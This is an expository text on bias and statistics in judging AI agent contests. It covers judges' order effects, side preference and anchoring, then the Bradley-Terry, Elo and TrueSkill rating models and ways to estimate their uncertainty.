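Such a test needs more judges than most contests have. Suppose an example raises one agent's share of the votes against a rival from 50% to 60%, which could easily change the winner. For an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need nearly 400 votes on that pair of agents from each group, even if every vote came from a different judge. A contest the size of BASALT, with about 760 votes per task across all entrants, could detect a small effect only by pooling many pairs. For instance, organisers could check whether episodes that resemble the example win more often among judges who saw it.

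Nobody seems to have published a direct test of anchoring with videos of agents, so its effect on a contest like BASALT is unknown. The experiments with chatbots and translations show that anchors can change people's judgements of text, but judging a video of an agent making a waterfall is a different task. BASALT's organisers could have gathered some evidence by showing the example videos to a random subset of judges.

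## Order and side effects

Judges can anchor on the last episode they watched as well as on an official example. Their verdicts may also depend on how long they have been judging and on which side of the screen an agent appears. None of this has anything to do with how well the agent did the task. Organisers need to distinguish four effects:

- Side preference: a judge favours the left or the right video, whichever agent is in it.
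- The previous episode: after a splendid waterfall, an ordinary one may look worse than it is (contrast), or some of the admiration may carry over to it (assimilation).
- Poor calibration: at the start of a session, a judge doesn't yet know what a good attempt looks like and plays safe with middling marks.
- Fatigue and drift: after fifty episodes, a judge may pay less attention, or may have become stricter without noticing.

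Most of the evidence on order effects comes from juries that score performers one at a time, as GDMC's judges do. Order should affect BASALT's judges less, because they compare two videos in each match, and a judge who has become stricter will be stricter on both.

### Late performers in music and skating

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels is a contest for young classical musicians with three public rounds. *The competition proceedings*, published by the competition, explains that candidates perform in an assigned order from the first round on. The order is drawn by lot, so strong and weak candidates are equally likely to perform early. If late performers still do better over many years, ability can't be the reason.

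Several studies of the Queen Elisabeth Competition's piano finals, including Glejser and Heyndels (2001), *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, found that the order of play was related to the results. Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this effect to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or whether good pianists would have succeeded anyway. In the eleven consecutive competitions they studied, the order of play was related to the results but not to ability, so some pianists received a better rank by luck.

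Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) point out that classical competitions often use the same order in every round, so a contestant who draws an early place may be stuck with it throughout. The fixed order could also hide part of the order effect, because pianists who played early and still reached the final had to overcome a disadvantage and may therefore be slightly better than the other finalists.

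In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with later positions whether or not jurors heard everybody before giving any marks, so delaying the marks did not remove the order effect. She proposed that jurors form an impression of each performer right away, regardless of when they write down the mark.

The best-known Eurovision figures are weaker evidence. Dean's *Important Eurovision research* quotes a newspaper report that between 1957 and 2003 the last act had a 13% chance of winning and the first act 6%. If these are simple counts, the last act won about six times and the first about three, a difference that could easily be luck. The trend across all positions is more convincing.

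Bruine de Bruin found the same trend in figure skating. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites an estimate that performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2 points on average. In a field of twenty, skating ten places later would raise a skater's result by about four places. Skaters who do well in the first round also perform later in the second, so a late draw in the first round can help them in both.

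Even when a random draw shows that position affects the score, the judges may not be the cause, because a skater who performs last knows what score she needs and may skate differently.

### What gymnastics and diving show about the previous performance

Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, looked for assimilation and contrast in judges' scores. At the 2004 Athens Olympics, gymnasts tended to score higher when the gymnast before them had scored high. The researchers acknowledged, however, that the order was not random. Coaches often put their best gymnast last, and if they order the whole team by ability, consecutive gymnasts will be similarly good. Their scores would then be correlated even if earlier routines had no influence on the judges.

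Damisch and colleagues also ran experiments, which are better evidence of cause. They led judges to see two gymnasts as similar or different, for example by changing their apparent nationalities. Scores moved towards the previous one (assimilation) when the gymnasts seemed similar and away from it (contrast) when they seemed different. Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, found a similar pattern when people graded two students in a row. Haar chose whether the first student did well or badly, so the second student's ability couldn't explain the result. Assimilation was the stronger effect overall.

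Evidence from real competitions with a random order is more mixed. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, analysed 1,434 routines from major finals between 2009 and 2017 in which the order was drawn by lot. They found no relation between a gymnast's execution score and the previous gymnast's.

They did find an advantage to performing later, but only for women, whose scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations per place. In a final of eight, that makes a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between performing first and last, which can matter in a close contest. In the 2012 Olympic beam final, Catalina Ponor, who performed second, and Aly Raisman, who performed last, tied for third place, and Raisman won the bronze medal on her execution score.

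For men the estimate was only 0.006 per place. The gap between the men's and women's estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the effect may not differ between them. If it does, Joustra and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that judges of women's gymnastics have more room for opinion because they also assess artistry. The researchers can't tell whether the judges became kinder or the later gymnasts performed better. The difficulty of the routines didn't change with the order, so the gymnasts at least don't seem to have changed their plans.

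In agent contests that use recorded episodes, the order in which a judge watches the episodes can't affect how the agents behaved, so any order effect must come from the judge.

Kramer (2017) found evidence of contrast in 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games (*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*). When each round was analysed separately, divers scored better after a poor dive and worse after a good one. Over whole events, each score was positively correlated with the one before, which could be mistaken for assimilation. This correlation arises because dives get harder and scores fall in later rounds, so similar scores are grouped together.

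If eight numbers are in random order, the average correlation between neighbours is about −0.14, because a very high number can only have lower ones beside it. Only a clearly more negative correlation would be evidence of contrast. The eight pairs of divers also kept the same order in all five or six rounds, so if a strong pair happened to follow a weak one, every judge saw them in that order each time.

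Research on essays doesn't settle whether a good performance raises or lowers the next score either. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment in which the same mediocre essays got higher marks after poor essays than after good ones, but adds that ratings in large examinations looked different. Organisers therefore can't safely correct for the previous episode by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and are better off varying which episode precedes each one.

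### Cautious marks at the start

Late performers may often score higher because judges avoid extreme marks early in a session. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) explain in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that a professor who gives the first student an A has no higher grade for a better one. A professor who fails the first student must also fail everyone who does equally badly, or be inconsistent. A middling first grade leaves room to grade later students higher or lower.

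In two experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of real oral exams. Some graders saw a given video first, and others saw it fifth. Across both experiments, good exams never received an A when graded first, but received one 11.5% of the time when graded fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4% of the time when graded first and 30.6% when graded fifth. Because the recordings were identical, the difference must have come from the graders.

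Judges may become this cautious just because they expect more performances. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people rated the same gymnastics routine as bad, average or good. Of those who expected no other routines, 57% chose "good" or "bad", compared with 25% of those who expected a series of eight. The groups were small, but everyone rated the routine before seeing any others, so earlier performances could not have influenced them.

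When judges avoid extreme scores early in a competition, good performers who go early are marked too low and bad ones too high. Nearly all the competitors in a piano or skating final are excellent, so it makes sense that performing late is an advantage there. In a contest where most agents fail, going early might well be an advantage.

In pairwise voting, judges can't save a top mark for later, but the order of matches may still affect how often they call a draw. A new judge might call a close match a draw because that seems safe, then pick winners more readily after seeing how small the differences usually are. Nobody seems to have tested this with videos of agents.

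### A model of scoring as you go

Wang and Pananjady turned the problem of early calibration into a mathematical model. A judge sees *n* items one at a time and must score each before seeing the next. The judge can't know where an item ranks among all *n*, but can see where it ranks among those shown so far. If the item in place *t* has rank *r*ₜ among the first *t* items, counting from the worst, its score is

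$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where *ε*ₜ is random error. The first item always ranks first out of one, so apart from error it scores 1/2, however good it is. Later scores can spread out as the judge learns what the others are like.

The judge in this model can produce a wrong ranking even while making the best possible guesses. Wang and Pananjady prove that, if all orders are equally likely and the judge has no other information, *r*ₜ/(*t* + 1) is the guess at an item's final position with the smallest average squared error.

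Suppose that five items appear in the following order.

| Item | True rank (5 is best) | Rank so far | Score without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| E | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

E is better than A but gets a lower score, because the judge marked A without any competition and E after three strong items.

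A better formula wouldn't avoid this, because with four or more items, any rule that uses only an item's place in the sequence and its rank so far must get some order wrong. The first item always receives the same score, *s*. If the worst item comes first and the second-worst comes fourth, the fourth must score more than *s*. If the best item comes first and the second-best comes fourth, the fourth must score less than *s*. But a second-best item in fourth place should score more than a second-worst item in fourth place, so no such rule can meet all three requirements.

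To see whether people behave like this, Wang and Pananjady asked online workers to judge the sizes of circles. The workers saw one circle at a time and placed it in one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest, and couldn't go back. Judging circles is very different from judging Minecraft houses, but circles have an undisputed order by size.

In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles, and each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers. The circles' average scores were closer together at the start than at the end. The two smallest circles got lower scores when they appeared later, and the largest got somewhat higher scores.

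In the second, all the workers scored the same five large circles last. Those who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, compared with 6.78 from those who had already seen the large ones.

The third experiment used the order in the table. Only 10 of 50 workers gave E a higher score than A. Poor memory explains some of the mistakes. But 25 workers correctly remembered afterwards that E was larger, and 16 of them had scored it no higher than A. When the researchers swapped A and E, so that the smallest circle came last, 49 of another 50 workers got the comparison right.

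The correction runs the model backwards:

1. Take the scores in the order in which the judge gave them.
2. Multiply the score in place *t* by *t* + 1 and round to the nearest possible rank.
3. Insert the item at that rank among the items already placed.
4. After the last item, read off the complete order.

In the example, A to D go into the list in the order they appeared. Multiplying E's score of 0.33 by 6 gives about 2, so E goes second from the bottom. The list becomes A, E, B, C, D, which is correct.

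Real judges start with some experience, so Wang and Pananjady replace *t* + 1 with *n*₀ + *t* + 1, where *n*₀ is the number of items the judge is assumed to have already seen. A large *n*₀ represents a judge with well-established standards and leaves the original ranking almost unchanged.

The correction reduced the ranking error in the third experiment, and in the second when *n*₀ was 5 or 10, but not when it was 0. In the first, which covered every order, the uncorrected scores already gave a good ranking and the correction adjusted them too far. The correction therefore helps most when the order is unusually misleading, but organisers rarely know whether theirs was. They would also have to guess *n*₀ for each judge. Wang and Pananjady recommend the method as an extra check rather than a replacement for the raw scores.

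GDMC's organisers could use it that way if they recorded the order in which each judge marked the settlements, and if judges didn't go back to change their marks. It would be simpler to have judges mark a few practice settlements first, which would give them the experience that *n*₀ is meant to represent.

### Long sessions of crowd work

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for traces of the previous answer in several sets of judgements by crowd workers. Their model was

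$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

where *Y*ₜ is a worker's current answer, *Y*ₜ₋₁ is the same worker's previous answer, *G*ₜ is a benchmark for the correct answer and *η* is random error. If workers judge every item on its merits, *β*₁ should be zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or a feeling that it's time for a different answer. For yes-or-no questions, they used the equivalent model for probabilities.

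In one task, which resembles a pairwise vote, workers read about two events and said which had happened first. After Mathur and colleagues removed people who always gave the same answer, *β*₁ was −0.51, so a worker facing an otherwise even choice would repeat the previous answer only about 44% of the time. Judges who have just voted "left" three times may similarly feel that the next answer should be "right".

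Translation scores showed the opposite effect. When workers rated sets of 100 translations, a high score tended to raise the next one slightly. The effect (*β*₁) was only 0.03 for good workers but 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among good workers it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of the session to 0.015 in the last, so practice seems to have outweighed tiredness.

Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored higher when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation and 0.12 when they averaged fifteen workers' scores. Averaging didn't remove the gap because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order.

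The size of the effect is hard to estimate. A *β*₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07, which may be too low because the benchmark was an average of workers who had seen the same order, so it included part of the effect. The raw gaps may be too high because they aren't adjusted for the possibility that better translations happened to follow good ones.

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of fatigue in 908 people who labelled tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". People may have tired and stopped looking for problems, or the later tweets may have been milder. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause, because each tweet had a fixed place in its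 batch. The trend is also less certain than it looks from the 44,550 labels, because they cover only 3,000 tweets.

A session of fifty tweets is also short compared with some contest work. BASALT's busiest judge in 2022 filled in roughly 300 forms, which would take about 25 hours at the average pace.

### An advantage on the left

Suppose two agents are equally good, but judges pick the left video 55% of the time. One agent happens to appear on the left in 80% of its matches. Its expected share of the wins is

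$$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.53$$

So it wins 53% of the votes without being any better. If it appeared on each side equally often, it would win 50%.

The 55% figure is invented. Published measurements of side preference among people who vote on AI agents seem rare, although arenas that record each answer's side could easily calculate it.

A preference for one side may also come from viewing order. Many judges probably play the left video first, so they watch the right one with a standard already in mind and remember the right one better when they vote. Organisers could separate the two effects by recording which video each judge plays first. In RoboArena, the equivalent problem is which policy runs first, and any mistake the evaluator makes in putting the objects back also affects the second policy's run.

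### Random sides, swapped pairs and balanced sequences

The simplest remedy is for the website to choose sides at random for every match. Two equal agents then each have a 50% chance of winning, even if the judges prefer the left. An agent may still appear on one side more often by chance, but the effect is small. Appearing on the left in 12 of 20 matches adds one percentage point on average to an agent's win rate, much less than the random variation in 20 votes, which has a standard deviation of about 11 points.

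Instead of assigning sides at random, organisers can have each agent in a pair appear equally often on each side. If judges favour one side 55% of the time, this reduces the variance of an agent's win rate by only about 1%, which is hardly worth complicating the software for. If they favoured it 70% of the time, the reduction would be 16%.

Neither method turns a careless vote into a useful one. Suppose one vote in ten goes to the left automatically and the rest are fair. The left side will then also win 55% of votes between equal agents. Even with balanced sides, an agent that deserves to win 70% of its matches will win only 68%. The ranking of the agents is still right on average, but the gap between them is smaller and takes more votes to detect.

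Showing a judge the same pair twice with the sides swapped helps to find judges who favour one side. A judge who votes for the same agent both times probably prefers it, but one who often votes for the same side both times may not be watching. One changed choice of agent proves little, since a careful judge may also change their mind about a close match. Judges may also recognise the videos and repeat their first answer to look consistent, so the second vote shouldn't count as a new opinion. Showing the swapped pair to a different judge is a better way to cancel side preference in the ranking.

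Swapping sides doesn't change the order in which a judge sees the matches. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that order effects differ between workers and tend to average out. A live jury can't do this because all its members hear the same pianist at the same time, but organisers with recorded episodes can do it with almost no extra effort.

With few entries and few judges, a balanced sequence is more dependable than a random one. The first GDMC contest had four entries and eight judges, which fits neatly:

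| Judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | C | A | D |
| 5 and 6 | C | D | B | A |
| 7 and 8 | D | A | C | B |

Each entry appears in each position for two judges and directly follows every other entry for two judges. If judges mark a point too low early on, every entry loses the same amount overall. But early caution lowers the marks of good entries and raises those of bad ones. Balancing the order spreads this caution evenly across the entries but still leaves their averages too close together. It also balances only which entry comes immediately before, so a spectacular settlement that judges remember for the rest of the day can still affect some entries more than others.

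Random ordering spreads the effects of judges' fatigue evenly over the agents, but it doesn't make tired judges more reliable. Organisers can limit the length of a session, and can repeat a few early matches near the end to see whether judges have become less consistent.

### Testing BASALT's votes

BASALT's 2022 votes allow a test for side preference. Of the 3,049 valid answers, 1,135 were draws, which leaves 1,914 votes for the left or the right. If the website assigned sides at random and judges had no side preference, about half of these votes should be for the left, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a 55% share for either side would be well outside that margin.

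A slight preference for the left might not show up in the overall vote share. In many matches one agent was obviously better, so a slight preference would not change the verdict. If only half of the decisive votes came from matches close enough to be affected, a 55% preference for the left in those matches would appear as 52.5% overall, barely outside the margin of error. An analyst should therefore also look separately at matches between agents with similar ratings.

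The margin also assumes that the votes are independent, but about ten workers cast at least a third of them. One busy worker who habitually chooses the left could produce a preference in the total that nobody else shares. It would be safer to calculate each worker's share of left votes first and then see how much the workers differ.

If agents weren't assigned to sides at random, the overall count could mislead, because better agents may have appeared more often on one side. The analyst could then compare how often an agent beat the same opponent from the left and from the right. Each pair of agents has only about three or four decisive votes per task, so the analyst would have to pool all the pairs or include a term for side in the rating model.

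Comparing the rejected answers in the public data with the valid ones is another check. If the left side wins much more often in the rejected answers, carelessness is the likely cause.

Fatigue would be harder to test for, even with a record of when each worker answered. Because the organisers didn't choose matches at random, the later ones may have been between more evenly matched agents. More draws towards the end could mean that the judges were tired or that the agents were harder to tell apart.

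## Turning votes into ratings

Counting wins is a poor way to rank agents that haven't all met the same opponents. Rating models adjust for differences in opponents by estimating every agent's strength together. LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model, chess federations use Elo and BASALT used TrueSkill. All three turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, but they process votes differently, so the same votes can produce different rankings.

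### The Bradley–Terry model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each agent *i* has a rating *u*ᵢ, and its chance of beating agent *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = F(u_i-u_j), \qquad F(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

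Two agents with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. The higher-rated agent has a 73% chance if it leads by 1 point and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. These chances depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding ten to every rating changes none of them. The software therefore has to fix the zero point, for example by making the ratings add up to zero.

The usual way to find the ratings is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the computer looks for the ratings that maximise

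$$\ell(u)=\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\log F(u_i-u_j)$$

At the maximum, every agent's expected number of wins against the opponents it actually met equals its actual number of wins.

Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 matches, and B beats C in 12 of 20. A's lead over B is ln(15/5), or 1.10, and B's lead over C is ln(12/8), or 0.41. A therefore leads C by 1.50 and should win about 82% of their matches, although the two have never met. This is useful when there are too many pairs to show judges, but it assumes that one number per agent is enough to predict every match.

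The votes must also connect the agents well enough. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) gives the usual condition: however the agents are split into two groups, each group must contain an agent that has beaten one in the other. An agent that wins every match breaks this condition, and its estimated rating is infinite. A human expert competing against Minecraft agents could easily win every match. If a draw counts as half a win for each side, a single draw is enough to keep the rating finite for an agent that wins all its other matches.

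### Elo

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess in 1959. After each match, it adjusts the two players' ratings and leaves all the others alone. For player A, the update is

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A-E_A), \qquad E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

*S*ₐ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *E*ₐ is the score that the current ratings predict. B loses as many points as A gains. The constant *K* sets the size of the adjustment. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) gives its value in chess as 10, 20 or 40, depending on the player's experience.

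The formula for *E*ₐ is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, on which A's lead of 1.10 over B becomes 191 points. LMArena still reports its ratings on this kind of scale. In December 2023, its leaderboard listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and an older version of GPT-4 at 1153, which implies that voters would prefer the newer model about 59% of the time.

Elo needs no special software, and Duffield and colleagues note that its predictions in sport are surprisingly hard to beat. It can be seen as a rough way to fit the Bradley–Terry model, since each update moves the two ratings slightly towards values that make the latest result more probable.

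### TrueSkill

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) presents a rating system designed for Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service. The system gives each agent a mean μ, which is the best estimate of its skill, and a deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.

In the model behind TrueSkill, an agent's performance in a match varies around its skill with a standard deviation of β. The agent with the better performance wins, unless the two performances are within a draw margin ε of each other, in which case the match is a draw. When W beats L, the update begins with three quantities:

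$$c^2=2\beta^2+\sigma_W^2+\sigma_L^2, \qquad t=\frac{\mu_W-\mu_L}{c}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{c}$$

Here *c* combines all the uncertainty about the match, and *t* is the winner's lead beforehand, measured in units of *c*. The new means and deviations are then

$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L-\frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w\right)$$

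$$v=\frac{\varphi(t-\alpha)}{\Phi(t-\alpha)}, \qquad w=v\,(v+t-\alpha)$$

The functions φ and Φ give the height of the standard bell curve at a point and the area under the curve to the left of that point. An unexpected result makes *v* large, so the means move further. An agent's mean also moves further when its σ is large, because less is known about the agent.

Two new agents on Xbox Live each start with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33, and β is 4.17, so *c* is 13.18. Their means are equal, so *t* is 0. If draws are impossible, *v* is 0.798 and *w* is 0.637. Each mean therefore moves by 8.33² / 13.18 × 0.798, or 4.2 points, which puts the winner at 29.2 and the loser at 20.8. Each variance shrinks to 74.5% of its old value, so both deviations fall to 7.19.

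For a draw between *i* and *j*, *t* is *i*'s lead, and TrueSkill replaces *v* and *w* with

$$\tilde v=\frac{\varphi(\alpha+t)-\varphi(\alpha-t)}{\Phi(\alpha-t)-\Phi(-\alpha-t)}, \qquad \tilde w=\tilde v^2+\frac{(\alpha-t)\,\varphi(\alpha-t)+(\alpha+t)\,\varphi(\alpha+t)}{\Phi(\alpha-t)-\Phi(-\alpha-t)}$$

A draw lowers the favourite's mean and raises the other agent's. Organisers set ε from the share of evenly matched games that they expect to end in a draw. If they expected 37%, which was the overall draw rate in BASALT 2022, ε would be about 2.84. The first vote between two new agents would then have these effects:

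| Draws expected | Vote | Means afterwards | Deviation of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Win | 29.2 and 20.8 | 7.19 |
| 37% | Win | 30.0 and 20.0 | 7.11 |
| 37% | Draw | 25.0 and 25.0 | 6.49 |

In TrueSkill, a draw reduces the uncertainty about two agents' skills more than a win does. A win only shows that one agent performed better, by any amount, while a draw shows that the two performances were close. This makes sense in chess, but a BASALT judge may call a draw because neither agent built anything or because the judge did not make the effort to choose. TrueSkill still treats such a vote as good evidence that the two agents are equally skilled.

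Xbox Live showed players μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate of skill, rather than the mean μ. This estimate starts at 0 and rises as the uncertainty σ shrinks. In a game that can't end in a draw, a new player's first win would raise it to 7.6. A contest that ranked its agents this way would favour those with more votes.

### Why the order of the votes matters

Elo ratings depend on the order of matches. Suppose A and B play twenty matches, and A wins the first ten and B wins the last ten. If both start with the same rating and *K* is 32, B ends about 130 points ahead, which implies that B would win 68% of further matches. If B wins the first ten instead, A ends about 130 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the total wins, so it rates them equally in either case.

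Elo gives more weight to recent matches. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less sense for a contest whose agents don't change during voting.

LMArena's founders first used Elo, and LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the ratings varied considerably. Adjusting *K* didn't solve the problem, so they shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and averaged the resulting ratings. They then switched to Bradley–Terry, which gave almost the same ranking as the averaged Elo scores. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) also examined how much language models' Elo scores depend on match order and on *K*.

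TrueSkill's order dependence is less obvious. If skills are fixed, exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in any order, but TrueSkill only approximates it. After each vote, it keeps a separate mean and deviation for each agent and loses the information about how their skills are related. As a result, if A beats B and B later turns out to be very strong, standard TrueSkill can't go back and raise A's rating (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008, *TrueSkill Through Time*).

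*TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025), a paper about software for the same method, gives an example in which agent *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. Each agent has one win and one loss, so all three should get the same rating. They all start at 0, but a single pass through the votes leaves *a* at −2.69 and *b* at 0.06, and the same equations put *c* at 0.22.

The remedy is to go through the votes repeatedly, each time removing a vote's old effect before adding its new one, until the ratings stop changing. In the example, all three agents then get a rating of 0. Dangauthier and colleagues did this for 3.5 million chess games in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, so BASALT's 3,049 votes would be quick to process. Readers can check whether the order of votes mattered in BASALT by shuffling the published votes several times, running standard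 TrueSkill on each shuffle, and seeing whether any agents change rank.

### TrueSkill or Elo for BASALT

Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo partly because it can handle comparisons of more than two agents, which might make judging cheaper. However, BASALT's judges only compared two at a time. If the organisers wanted judges to rank several videos at once, they could also use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings.

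They also point out that TrueSkill estimates the uncertainty of each rating and Elo doesn't. This is a good reason to reject Elo, but not to prefer TrueSkill to Bradley–Terry, which their comparison leaves out and whose intervals are easy to calculate. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind its leaderboards, the top model has a rating of 1124 (95% interval 1118 to 1131) and the second has 1098 (1082 to 1114). Milani and colleagues' own table of overall scores lists BASALT's best agent at 0.73 and the runner-up at 0.13, without giving any uncertainty.

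Finally, they argue that TrueSkill adjusts quickly when a new agent arrives. This matters on Xbox Live, where a new player needs suitable opponents after a few games. It can also help organisers decide which match to show next while voting continues. Once all the votes are in, speed no longer matters, because organisers can fit the ratings to all of them at once.

For matches between two players, the choice between TrueSkill and Elo may not affect the results much. When Herbrich and colleagues tested both on one-against-one games of Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of games and Elo in 33.2%. TrueSkill was much better at identifying close matches, which helps when choosing which players to pair.

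Two better arguments for TrueSkill in BASALT are that it has an explicit rule for draws and that its starting values prevent an undefeated agent from getting an infinite rating. A version that goes through the votes repeatedly until the ratings settle would keep both advantages, so it seems a better choice than either Elo or a single pass of TrueSkill.

### What the uncertainty means

If A beats B in 15 of 20 matches, the Bradley–Terry estimate of A's lead is 1.10 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 2.11. That interval corresponds to a 52% to 89% chance of A beating B, so twenty votes suggest that A is better but leave the size of its lead uncertain.

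Two agents' intervals can overlap even when one agent is probably better than the other. In LMArena's example, the second model's interval is 1082 to 1114 and the fourth model's is 1073 to 1086. The gap between their ratings is 18.5 points, and the margin of error for that gap is about 17 if the errors in the two ratings are independent, so the second model is probably better. LMArena, now called Arena, also publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given all the intervals. Among the ten models in the example, the second could rank anywhere from second to sixth. This range is cautious because the best rank assumes that the model's score is at the top of its interval while all the others are at the bottom of theirs, and the worst rank assumes the reverse.

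TrueSkill's deviations also give a poor estimate of the uncertainty in the gap between two agents. After one win between two new agents, combining their deviations of 7.19 gives an uncertainty of 10.2 for the gap, but the model implies 8.3. The errors in the two ratings are correlated because the vote is evidence of which agent is better, but not of whether both are good or both are bad. Standard TrueSkill discards this correlation. The discrepancy is much smaller when each agent has met many opponents.

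All these figures also depend on the model being right. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry gives confidence intervals for the rankings only if its conditions hold. The usual calculation makes four main assumptions.

The assumption that skills are fixed is reasonable in a contest with frozen agents, but less safe for commercial models, whose owners can change them without notice. LMSYS originally combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4, but separating them gave ratings of 1201 and 1152. TrueSkill can allow for changing skills by adding a little uncertainty over time. Organisers should turn this off for frozen agents.

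The model gives each agent a single rating for all seeds and judges, so it can't represent a cycle in which A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or an agent that is excellent on mountains and hopeless in swamps. The curve that converts a rating gap into a chance of winning may also be wrong. Yamasaki proposes estimating the curve from the votes, but this requires enough votes to measure win rates at many different rating gaps.

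Chiang and colleagues partly deal with this by using "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate uncertainty from the differences between the actual votes and the Bradley–Terry predictions. With enough votes, the resulting intervals are valid even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. But they are intervals for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings, and they don't show whether a single rating summarises an agent well.

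The basic model treats judges as interchangeable because it doesn't record who cast each vote. If some judges prefer towers and others prefer cottages, it estimates an average preference across the judges who voted, giving more weight to those who voted more often.

Independence between votes is the assumption that BASALT most clearly breaks, because the same videos and judges appear repeatedly. Each agent received about 90 votes per task on only about ten videos, so luck in a single video affects about nine votes.

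There is a simple formula for how much this matters. When there are *m* votes on each video, and votes on the same video have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the agent's win rate is larger than the independent calculation suggests by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho$$

With ten videos, nine votes per video and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same video, the variance of an agent's win rate is 2.6 times what it would be if all votes were independent. For an agent that wins half its matches, this raises the standard error from 5.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Collecting unlimited votes on the same ten videos would only reduce it to 7.1 points, but the usual calculation, which assumes independent votes, would give an error close to zero.

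Votes from the same judge cause a similar problem. In BASALT, one busy worker's dislike of an agent could count against it many times. This is less of a concern in arenas. Chiang and colleagues collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Resampling judges and seeds

Many leaderboards estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws a random sample from the real votes, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. Doing this many times shows how much the ratings might vary. LMSYS used this method for its Bradley–Terry ratings. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, used 100 samples. That is rather few for a 95% interval, since each end depends on only the two or three most extreme results.

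Drawing single votes still treats them as independent. To allow for shared seeds, organisers should draw whole seeds:

1. Group the votes by seed.
2. Draw as many seeds as there were in the contest, with repeats allowed. Some seeds will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Fit the ratings to all the votes from those seeds, counting a seed's votes twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and record the gap between each pair of agents every time.

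The middle 95% of the recorded gaps between two agents forms an interval that accounts for chance variation between seeds. In BASALT, both videos in a match came from the same seed, so the interval also accounts for chance variation between individual episodes. If a contest has several episodes of each agent on every seed, organisers can draw seeds first and then episodes within them.

The same procedure works for judges. If a judge who cast many votes strongly favours one agent, that agent's rating will change a lot depending on how often the judge is drawn, and its interval will be wide. To account for judges and seeds together, organisers can draw both and weight each vote by the number of times its judge was drawn multiplied by the number of times its seed was drawn. If the judge is drawn twice and the seed three times, the vote counts six times.

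Ten seeds are too few for a precise interval, and the one they give will usually be slightly too narrow. It is still more useful than a more precise one that ignores variation between seeds. Some resamples may leave an agent with only wins, so the rating model needs starting values like TrueSkill's or a small penalty on extreme ratings.

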